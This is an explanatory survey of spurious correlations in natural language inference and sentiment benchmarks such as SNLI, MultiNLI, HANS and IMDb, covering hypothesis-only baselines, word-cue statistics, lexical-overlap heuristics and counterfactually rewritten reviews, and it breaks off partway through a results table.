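# Spurious correlations in natural language inference and sentiment benchmarks, and the methods for removing them

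## What do these benchmarks test, and when is a correlation in them spurious?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a few labels. Researchers train it on thousands of correctly labeled examples, then count how often it labels new examples correctly. A benchmark is a public dataset for doing this, which lets researchers compare classifiers on the same examples. In many benchmarks, some feature of the text predicts the label without being what makes the label correct. This is called a spurious correlation, and it is a shortcut if a trained model uses it. A model that uses shortcuts can score well on the benchmark but fail on text where the correlation does not hold. Since about 2018, researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds software for human language, have put a lot of work into finding such correlations and into debiasing, which means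 training models that rely on them less.

Much of this work uses two tasks. In the first, natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides how they relate. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained the task to their workers with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true if the premise is, so its label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so its label is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of dogs that are running, so its label is contradiction. The labels depend on what an ordinary reader would infer, which is a looser standard than logical proof.

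In sentiment classification, the classifier reads a single text and decides whether the opinion it expresses is positive or negative. For example, one film review contains the sentence "This film doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor." Nearly all the evaluative words in it are positive, but the sentence is negative because "doesn't" negates everything that follows.

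### Where the examples come from

The dog example comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), from 2015. Bowman and colleagues showed about 2,500 crowd workers captions of photographs, without the photographs, and asked them to write three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 sentence pairs, with 550,152 for training and 10,000 each for development and testing. Tying both sentences to one scene makes it clear that they describe the same event, which was often uncertain in older datasets. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both are about the same boat.

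For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label without knowing what the writer had intended. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases, and all five in 58%. So the labels are mostly sound, but this check can't detect spurious correlations, because workers judged one pair at a time and a spurious correlation is a pattern across pairs. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) says that the patterns it reports skew the sample without making any single example wrong.

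Because captions describe concrete scenes, SNLI has little about time, belief or possibility. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI to fill that gap. Its 433,000 pairs take their premises from ten kinds of source, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and fiction. The procedure was almost the same as for SNLI. A worker saw a premise and wrote three sentences, one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect.

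The sentiment datasets were built the other way round, from text that already existed. The IMDb dataset of 2011 consists of 50,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half for training and half for testing. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, took the labels from the reviewers' scores, counting 4 or less out of 10 as negative and 7 or more as positive, and left out the reviews in between. They also guarded against a spurious correlation. In an older collection of 2,000 reviews, 1,299 shared their film with at least one other review, and in the usual random splits about half of the test reviews had the same film and label as a training review. A classifier could therefore do well by memorising character names. To prevent this, Maas and colleagues allowed at most 30 reviews per film and used different films for training and testing, which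 removes cues that belong to one film but not cues that many films share.

SST-2 comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) presented in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They took 11,855 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, split them into 215,154 phrases with an automatic parser, and had three people rate each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. Removing the neutral sentences leaves 6,920 for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included the positive/negative version in *GLUE*, a collection of nine language tasks, under the name SST-2. The GLUE training set has 67,349 items, according to *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023). Most of these must be phrases, since the treebank has fewer than 12,000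 sentences.

The kinds of spurious correlation in a benchmark depend on whether its text was written to fit a label. Workers on SNLI and MultiNLI started with a label and wrote a sentence to match it, so any habits they had when writing, say, contradictions ended up in the text. Spurious correlations that arise this way are called annotation artifacts. Film reviewers weren't writing for a dataset, and the correlations in IMDb and SST-2 mostly reflect which films people choose to review and how they talk about them.

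All four datasets are old by the field's standards but are still in use. *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluates large language models on SNLI and MultiNLI, and *LiME* (2026) includes SST-2 among its test tasks.

### Standard training, and two kinds of test

A modern classifier outputs a probability for each label. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to label $y$ on text $x$. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation, looks for the parameters that minimise the average cross-entropy loss over the $N$ training examples:

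$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label of example $i$. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, that example adds about 0.1 to the sum. At 0.5 it adds about 0.7, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps that lower the average.

The loss depends only on the probability a model assigns to the correct label. If one model assigns 0.9 by working out the reviewer's opinion, and another assigns 0.9 because the review contains a word that often occurs with that label, their losses on that example are equal. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) argue more generally, in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, that standard statistical learning has no concept that separates a spurious association from a genuine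 one.

The usual test does not show whether a model relies on a spurious correlation. Dataset builders normally collect all the examples in one way and then split them into training and test sets, so any correlation the model learned in training also holds in the test data, which are called in-distribution. Detecting this reliance requires out-of-distribution data, which here means test data in which the spurious correlation is absent or reversed. In HANS, a test set from 2019, all the words of each hypothesis also occur in its premise, yet half the pairs are not entailments. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, quote the premise "Probably the artists saw the authors", which does not entail that the artists saw the authors.

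Kaushik and colleagues made out-of-distribution data by rewriting. They asked people to edit IMDb reviews so that the verdict flipped and everything else stayed as it was. A recurrent neural network that had trained on original reviews got 79.3% right on other originals and 55.7% on the edited ones, where guessing would give about 50%. (BERT, a larger model with prior training on general text, lost less on this task.)

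A test set can contain new kinds of text and still not be out-of-distribution in this sense. MultiNLI's "matched" test set takes its premises from the same five kinds of source as the training data, and its "mismatched" test set takes them from the other five. But workers wrote the hypotheses for both sets in the same way. Gururangan and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only model, a classifier that isn't given the premise, and it scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched one. Always guessing the most common label gives about 35%. Changing the sources barely lowered this model's accuracy, so a good mismatched score is weak evidence that a classifier has avoided the artifacts.

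### Two definitions of "spurious"

So far, "spurious" has meant that the feature is not what makes the label correct. Two common definitions make this precise, but they differ on whether ordinary words count as spurious features.

The statistical definition needs only counts. A cue is correlated with the label if knowing that the cue is present changes the odds:

$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{cue}) \neq P(\text{label})$$

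Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a language understanding task, any correlation between a label and a single simple feature, such as one word, is spurious. For example, "amazing" appears more often in favourable reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear under negation or in sarcasm, and does not decide on that word alone. They also model how a dataset acquires such correlations. Suppose there are two labels and a word is at first equally common with both. The person building the dataset discards, with probability $r$, each example that pairs the word with the unexpected label. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the expected label then has a share of $1/(2-r)$, which is two thirds when $r = 0.5$. Collecting more data in the same way does not change this share and only makes its deviation from one half easier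 to detect.

The statistical definition is too broad to determine which correlations to remove. Eisenstein (2022) shows why in *Informativeness and Invariance*, using the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Suppose half of all restaurant reviews are positive, but 80% of those that mention pizza are positive because reviewers happen to like it. "Pizza" then predicts a positive label, as does "amazing". The definition treats the two words alike, though hardly anyone would want a sentiment classifier to ignore "amazing".

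Under the causal definition, a correlation between a cue and the label is spurious if changing the cue, and leaving the rest of the text alone, would not change the correct label. In the imagined reviews, "pizza" is spurious because changing it to "movie" leaves the review positive, whereas "amazing" is not, because the review is no longer positive if the word becomes "greasy".

Counting alone also cannot establish that a word is irrelevant. Eisenstein constructs a case where happy reviewers write "was great" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often, and unhappy ones write "was disappointing" and "wasn't great" equally often. "Great" occurs as often in negative reviews as in positive ones, and so do "was" and "wasn't". No single word predicts the label, yet swapping any of them for its opposite reverses the sentiment. Real text is almost never this balanced, which is why a purely statistical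 search turns up so many correlations. Eisenstein recommends targeting cues that predict the label in the data even though changing them would not change the correct label.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways a cue can be associated with the correct label without affecting it. One is a common cause. For example, fans of romantic comedies may give higher scores than fans of horror, whatever they watch. The other is selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror will look better in the dataset than it does in general. The first example links horror to lower scores and the second links it to higher ones, so the correlation between a cue like genre and the label can easily change sign from one collection of reviews to the next.

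The causal definition also suggests how to test a model. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests from sensitivity tests. An invariance test makes an edit that is irrelevant to the label, such as changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", and the prediction should stay the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest edit that changes the correct label, and the prediction should change too.

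The causal definition requires someone to know what the correct label would be after the edit, and the dataset does not contain that information. The definition also fits some cues badly. Joshi and colleagues give the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", which contradicts its premise. Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so the word is not spurious under the causal definition. But workers also use negation because it is a quick way to write a contradiction, so the correlation in the dataset comes partly from that habit and partly from the word's meaning. Researchers disagree about how much of this mixed correlation a model should ignore.

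The word "genre" has two meanings in this literature. In work on reviews, it means the type of film, such as horror, romance or comedy, which may be a cue for the sentiment label. In work on MultiNLI, it means the kind of source the premise came from, such as telephone speech or a travel guide, and it mainly determines whether a pair belongs to the matched or the mismatched set. MultiNLI treats fiction as a single genre, even though it includes mysteries and westerns.

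"Bias" here means dataset bias, which is one or more spurious correlations in the data, and "debiasing" does not refer to social prejudice as such. Dataset bias and social prejudice can overlap, since a stereotype can also be a pattern in a dataset. For example, Gururangan and colleagues cite evidence of gender and racial stereotypes in the hypotheses that SNLI workers wrote.

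## Which cues give away the answer in inference datasets?

A simple way to look for annotation artifacts in an inference dataset is to hide the premises. The label describes how two sentences relate, so without artifacts, a classifier that reads only the hypothesis would do little better than always guessing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only model using fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered bag of words and two-word sequences. It scored about 53% on MultiNLI and 67.0% on the SNLI test set, where always guessing the most common label would score 34.3%. Two other hypothesis-only classifiers, one of them a neural network, scored about the same.

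### The habits behind the cues

One SNLI item shows most of the crowd workers' habits that give away the answer. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For the entailed hypothesis, the worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock", which leaves out everyone's sex and turns an exact number into a minimum. The neutral hypothesis, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", adds a purpose that the premise doesn't mention. The contradiction, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", uses negation.

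Word counts over the whole dataset show the same habits. In SNLI, the words most strongly associated with entailment include "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which are safe generalisations of "dog", "guitar" and "beach". "Least", as in "at least", is another. In MultiNLI, they include "some", "something", "sometimes" and "various". Across the two datasets, the words associated with neutral hypotheses include modifiers such as "tall", "sad" and "popular", superlatives such as "first", "favorite" and "most", and the word "because". All of these can add a plausible detail that the premise doesn't settle.

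Hypotheses labeled as contradictions often contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Some words with no negative meaning are also common in them. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, "naked" contradicts any description of clothing, and "cat" is probably common because many of the photographs used to build SNLI show dogs.

None of the top five contradiction words in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradictions, and in MultiNLI the maximum is 7.6%. A score of 67% therefore has to come from many different cues.

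The length of the hypothesis is one cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with at most 5 are entailments. The pattern is weaker in MultiNLI. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that crowd workers often produced an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs.

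The instructions may have encouraged some of these cues. In the dog example that Bowman and colleagues showed their workers, the entailed hypothesis uses "animals" and "outdoors", the neutral one adds a purpose, and the contradiction mentions a couch. Gururangan and colleagues think this example primed the workers. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because workers asked to contradict a caption about someone running outside might have thought of a couch anyway. Separating the two explanations would require having workers write new hypotheses after seeing a different example.

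### Two ways to measure a word cue

To rank the words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word $w$ and a label $y$ occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)} = \log \frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

PMI is zero when the word carries no information about the label. If a word occurs only in contradictions, and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, its PMI with that label is $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

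A word that occurs only once in the whole dataset also reaches this maximum. To correct for this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to each word's raw count for each label. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, then has counts of 103, 100 and 100. Contradictions make up 34% of its adjusted total instead of 100%, and it drops from the top of the ranking. This works, but the choice of 100 is arbitrary.

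Gardner and colleagues instead used a z-statistic, which takes the number of occurrences into account directly:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of the word's $n$ occurrences that have the label, and $p_0$ is the share expected if the word and label were unrelated, which is one third in SNLI. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation from $p_0$.

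Suppose 45% of the hypotheses containing some word are contradictions. If the word appears in 1,000 hypotheses, the denominator is about 0.0149, and $z$ is $0.1167 / 0.0149$, or about 7.8. If it appears in only 50, the denominator is about 0.0667 and $z$ is about 1.75. Unsmoothed PMI is 0.30 in both cases.

A $z$ of 1.75 is weak evidence even for a single word, and Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, many of which would look unusual by chance. They therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000 (a Bonferroni correction), giving a threshold of roughly $z = 5$. A word whose examples are 45% contradictions passes this threshold after about 400 occurrences.

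PMI and the z-statistic disagree most about common words. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) counts two-word sequences in SNLI. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always with the contradiction label. "In the" has a count of 33,127 and a contradiction share of only 42%. If these counts are total occurrences, PMI is 1.10 for "nobody is" and 0.23 for "in the", but the z-statistics are about 60 and 33, both far above the threshold.

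Román Jaimes treats "in the" as noise and proposes a measure that ranks it lower, but Gardner and colleagues would keep it. In their analysis, the words with the highest z-statistics for the neutral label are "for" and "to", and the highest for entailment is "there". These seem to come from the same habits, since purpose clauses use "to" and "for", and "There are..." is a convenient way to begin a vague true statement. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) lists the 50 content words with the highest z-scores for contradiction, and they include "man" and "woman". This is consistent with workers replacing those words with "person" when they wrote entailments.

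It is less clear how much the mild cues matter to a trained model. Gardner and colleagues took ALBERT, a neural language model trained further on SNLI, and gave it single-word inputs, leaving either the premise or the hypothesis empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics to the 50 with the lowest. The high group raised the model's probability for the label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. But a one-word input is unlike anything in the training data, and choosing words by z-statistic can group strong cues such as "nobody" with mild ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much the mild ones contribute.

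### Do datasets built in other ways have the same problem?

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the hypothesis-only test on ten datasets. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest gains in proportion to that baseline were on the two datasets whose hypotheses workers had written to fit a label: 69.0% against 34.3% on SNLI, and about 55% against 35% on MultiNLI. The hypotheses in the other eight datasets came from rules, existing texts or automatic systems. Four of these datasets showed gains of 4 to 21 points, and four showed none.

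Those four gains had different causes. One of the datasets, FN+, consists of sentences in which a program replaced a word with a supposed paraphrase. Bad replacements often produced ungrammatical hypotheses, such as "That is the way the system creations", and the model had apparently learned to detect the bad grammar. When Poliak and colleagues checked samples of 50 by hand, 88% of the hypotheses that the model correctly called entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly called not entailed.

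The 21-point gain came from SPR, a dataset that asks about properties of the participants in an event. The hypothesis-only model reached 86.6% on it, above the best published score of 80.6% for models that saw both sentences. But anyone can guess that a hypothesis calling experts sentient is true and one calling a campaign sentient is false. Such guesses rely on knowledge about the world, and it's debatable whether a model should be faulted for using it.

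*Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) compared SNLI with SICK, an older dataset that also draws on photo captions. A Naive Bayes classifier using only the words of the hypothesis scored 63.3% on SNLI. On SICK it scored 56.7%, exactly the share of the most common label, because it answered "neutral" for all but 8 of the 4,927 test pairs. Tsuchiya suggests that the difference arises because SICK's sentences came from hand-written rules. The comparison isn't quite clean, because SICK has only 4,500 training pairs, about a hundredth as many as SNLI, so the classifier had much less to learn from. Gururangan and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that negation and word overlap predict SICK's labels well.

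Replacing the workers with language models made the artifacts worse, at least with models from 2023. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral write new hypotheses for a third of the training premises, using nearly the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received. Hypothesis-only classifiers built on BERT scored between 86% and 96% on the models' hypotheses, compared with 72% on those written by people.

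The models wrote very repetitive hypotheses. "Swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's hypotheses, and 92% of the uses of "swimming" are in contradictions. A Naive Bayes classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each machine-written dataset but barely beat guessing on SNLI. Two of the words that give away Llama's neutral hypotheses, "Someone" and "catch", come from the neutral example in its prompt, which lends some support to the priming explanation. But language models often copy from their prompts, so this is only weak evidence about people.

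Poliak and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes an inference dataset report a hypothesis-only score, and some still do. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian culture, reports F1 scores of 21% to 29% for two language models that saw only the hypotheses, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. A low score is evidence against cues in the hypotheses only if the models were first trained on hypotheses from the same dataset, since otherwise they couldn't have learned its writers' habits. A low score also can't rule out cues that involve both the premise and the hypothesis.

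### How models that read both sentences do without the cues

To test whether ordinary inference models benefit from these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" examples, which fastText had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" examples, which it had not. They then trained three neural inference models, DAM, ESIM and DIIN, on complete premise-hypothesis pairs and tested them on both parts. The table gives accuracy in percent, using the matched test set for MultiNLI. Results on the mismatched set were within one point of these.

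| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

All three models score more than 20 points lower on the hard examples than on the easy ones. The hard examples are defined as those fastText gets wrong, so a model that relied on exactly the same cues would get them all wrong too. The three models must therefore be using the premise to some extent.

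The size of the gap probably overstates the effect of the artifacts. Some easy examples are also easy for a reader who sees both sentences. SNLI contains the hypothesis "The man is sleeping", for instance, which all five workers labeled a contradiction, and no subtle reasoning is needed to see that it conflicts with a premise about a man doing something active. (Dropping the easy examples from the training data is not a simple fix either, since without the contradictions that contain "no", the word becomes a cue for the other two labels.)

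In a more direct test, Tsuchiya split SNLI's test set in the same way, using his Naive Bayes classifier, and trained two recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence word by word. One scored 87.8% on the easy part and 57.8% on the hard part, and the other scored 90.1% and 65.6%. He then replaced every word in the test premises with the symbol that the networks use for unknown words, so the only words they could use were in the hypotheses. The networks scored 33.7% and 34.7% on the hard part, about what guessing among the three labels would give, but they still scored 66.0% and 56.7% on the easy part.

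So both networks had learned to predict labels from hypotheses alone, even though they had trained on complete pairs. But this test doesn't measure how much they do so when the premise is readable, because a row of unknown words is an unusual input and may make a network rely more on the hypothesis.

### Lexical overlap and HANS

A hypothesis-only classifier, or a ranking of single words, can't find a cue that depends on comparing the two sentences. *UNMASK* (2026) notes that PMI misses such cues, for example the ratio of the sentences' lengths. The best-studied cue of this kind is lexical overlap, the degree to which the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise.

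McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI follow three rules of thumb:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This correctly gives "The banker saw the actor" from "The banker near the judge saw the actor."
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. This correctly gives "Tourists helped the lawyer" from "Angry tourists helped the lawyer."
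- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. This correctly gives "The actor slept" from "Before the actor slept, the senator ran."

Each rule is a special case of the one before it, and all three usually work on MultiNLI. When every word of a training hypothesis occurs in the premise, the label is entailment in 2,158 cases and another label in 261, so the first rule is right 89% of the time. The corresponding counts are 1,274 and 72 for the second rule, and 1,004 and 58 for the third. A model may learn little even from the exceptions. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as with "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could keep the overlap rule and handle these cases with a separate rule about negation.

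Because the exceptions are rare in MultiNLI, McCoy and colleagues generated their own. HANS has 30 templates, five entailed and five non-entailed for each rule, and 1,000 sentence pairs per template. A template is a sentence pattern with slots, such as "The [noun 1] near the [noun 2] [verb]", which is paired with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]".

The vocabulary is small and interchangeable. Doctors, lawyers and senators can all plausibly see, help or advise each other, so a model can't find the answer from how likely a hypothesis sounds. McCoy and colleagues also avoided verbs that were rare in MultiNLI in the constructions they needed. They used only two labels because it is often unclear whether a non-entailed pair is neutral or a contradiction. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge. Both "neutral" and "contradiction" therefore count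 as "not entailed".

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it got 95%, 99% and 98% of the entailed pairs right for the three rules, but only 16%, 4% and 16% of the non-entailed pairs, where guessing would have given 50%. Its average over all of HANS is about 55%, close to chance, because it answered "entailment" almost every time. DAM and ESIM did even worse on the non-entailed pairs, getting at most 3% right for any rule. The next table has an example from each of the 15 non-entailed templates, with BERT's accuracy on that template.

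| Rule that fails | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% |
| Lexical overlap | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 25% |
| Lexical overlap | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 18% |
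| Lexical overlap | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% |
| Lexical overlap | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% |
| Subsequence | The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 2% |
| Subsequence | The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 6% |
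| Subsequence | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | 1% |
| Subsequence | The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0% |
| Subsequence | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | 10% |
| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 50% |
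| Constituent | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0% |
| Constituent | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% |
| Constituent | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 1% |
| Constituent | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 8% |

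Some of the better scores may not reflect better understanding. BERT got 39% right on premises with two objects joined by "and", but its accuracy dropped to 77% on the matching entailed template. Part of the 39% may come from BERT answering "entailment" less often for such sentences in general.

Some of these sentences are hard for people too, so McCoy and colleagues tested 95 crowd workers and three linguists. The linguists averaged 97% and the crowd workers 76%, well below the 92% that earlier work found for the same population on MultiNLI. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). If they had been following the overlap rules, nearly all their mistakes would have been on non-entailed pairs, as BERT's were.

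BERT can learn the difference if its training data includes examples of it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to MultiNLI and retrained BERT, it got almost every HANS pair right. To test whether it had memorised the templates, they repeated the experiment with some templates left out. BERT still scored 93% on withheld pairs like the one about the secretary who admired the senator. It scored 0% on withheld passives where the hypothesis does follow, such as "The tourists supported the authors" from "The authors were supported by the tourists". The training data still contained passives where the hypothesis doesn't follow, and BERT had probably learned a new shortcut from them, labelling any pair with a passive premise "not entailed".

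## Which words and film genres predict sentiment in review datasets?

A sentiment classifier reads a single text, so researchers can't hide half of the input as they do when they hide the premise of an inference pair. Instead, they look for words that predict a review's sentiment without expressing an opinion. In the fullest study of this kind, Kaushik and colleagues had people rewrite IMDb reviews to reverse their sentiment, and found that simple classifiers associate "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones.

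### How the rewriting worked

Kaushik and colleagues left out the longest fifth of the reviews and drew 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, two workers separately rewrote each review. They had to make the opposite label fit, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. Each rewrite took about five minutes and earned the worker $0.65. Kaushik and colleagues checked every rewrite by hand, rejected about 2%, and kept one per review at random. Sixty reviews had no acceptable rewrite, which left 1,707 pairs of original and rewritten reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

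To flip a review's sentiment, some workers swapped the opinion words. One of the "worst" scenes in a sports movie became one of the "wildest", and the rating after it went from 3 stars to 8. Others kept the praise but undercut it, changing a world that "is fantastic" to one that "is supposed to be fantastic". There is usually more than one way to flip a review. When two workers revised the same review, both changed only 25.5% of the positions that either changed, on average, and 16.2% in the longest reviews.

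The next table gives accuracy in percent, first on the 488 original test reviews and then on their rewrites. The SVM (support vector machine) is a linear classifier that adds up a learned weight for each word. Naive Bayes also uses only word counts. The Bi-LSTM is a recurrent network. ELMo, like BERT, is pretrained on general text.

| Training reviews | SVM | Naive Bayes | Bi-LSTM | ELMo | BERT |
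|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 74.9 / 47.3 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 81.9 / 66.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 rewrites | 58.3 / 91.2 | 50.9 / 88.7 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 63.8 / 82.0 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 / 87.3 | 86.1 / 91.2 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 85.0 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 82.4 / 48.2 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 82.4 / 61.1 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 / 60.9 | 84.3 / 42.8 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 86.5 / 64.3 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
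| 19,000 originals and 1,700 rewrites | 87.8 / 76.2 | 85.2 / 48.4 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 88.3 / 84.6 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

After training on 1,700 original reviews, the SVM's accuracy drops from 80.0% on originals to 51.0% on rewrites, about chance, while BERT's drops only 5.2 points. The SVM still responds to some of the edits. A review and its rewrite have opposite labels, so a model that always gave both the same label would get exactly one right in each pair, and its two accuracies would add up to 100%. The SVM's add up to 131%, so it must have classified both versions correctly in at least 31% of the pairs. The same calculation gives at least 70% for BERT.

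Irrelevant words also cannot explain the whole drop. When a worker reverses a review's sentiment by adding "supposed to be", the word "fantastic" stays in the text, and a model that only adds up word weights will probably still count that word as praise.

### Genre words

The SVM's weights are more direct evidence, because they show which words it used. The words with the largest positive weights included "romantic", "life", "my" and "both", and those with the most negative weights included "horror", "jesus", "script" and "minutes". Kaushik and colleagues regard all of these as irrelevant and write that the workers never edited them. That isn't quite right for "even", which is also on their list but was, by their own counts, among the words that workers most often removed and inserted. "Romantic" and "horror" are clearer examples of irrelevant words, since they name film genres.

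Combining originals and rewrites removes these cues. Suppose 100 original reviews contain "horror" and 70 of them are negative. Workers leave the word in, so the rewrites add 100 more "horror" reviews, of which 70 are positive. The combined set then has 100 positive and 100 negative "horror" reviews, and the word no longer predicts sentiment. An SVM trained on the combined set gave little weight to "horror" and "romantic". On original reviews, the SVM scored 1.4 points lower than when trained on 3,400 originals, and BERT scored 1.7 points lower, while the other three models improved. Adding the 1,700 rewrites to 19,000 originals helped less, at least for the simple models, presumably because the originals far outnumbered the rewrites.

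In another experiment, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews and trained models on the remaining text. That text would contain only irrelevant cues if the deleted passages held every expression of sentiment, but two workers seldom changed the same words, so deleting one worker's edits probably leaves some real opinions behind. On intact test reviews, the SVM scored 57.8%, Naive Bayes 59.1% and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%. The remaining text therefore does predict the label a little, though these scores are more like an upper limit on what the three models got from irrelevant words. ELMo scored 50.3% and BERT 49.2%, no better than guessing.

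Ratings written into the text, such as "4/10", are harder to classify. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) lists them as a spurious correlation in IMDb. But workers changed ratings when they flipped a review's sentiment, and a reader would take "8 stars out of 10" as a verdict. Under the causal definition, a rating is therefore not spurious, although a model can predict the sentiment from it alone.

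### Do the rewrites help on other kinds of text?

High accuracy on the rewrites doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to recognize sentiment. The SVM scored 91.2% on rewrites after training on rewrites, but only 80.0% on originals after training on the same number of originals. The rewrites seem to be easier, perhaps because workers often used the same few words. "Great", "good", "best" and "amazing" are among the words they inserted most often to make a review positive. BERT could also distinguish originals from rewrites 77.3% of the time, so a model might learn to treat the two differently.

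Text from other sources makes a better test. Kaushik and colleagues used Amazon product reviews, tweets, and Yelp reviews of local businesses. These test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, which can distort accuracy. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison on balanced test sets, without ELMo and with a different version of the Bi-LSTM. In each cell of the table, the first number is for training on 3,400 originals, and the second is for training on a mix of originals and rewrites of the same total size.

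| Test set | SVM | Naive Bayes | Bi-LSTM | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74.7 → 77.1 | 66.9 → 82.6 | 65.9 → 82.7 | 79.1 → 78.4 | 80.0 → 85.1 |
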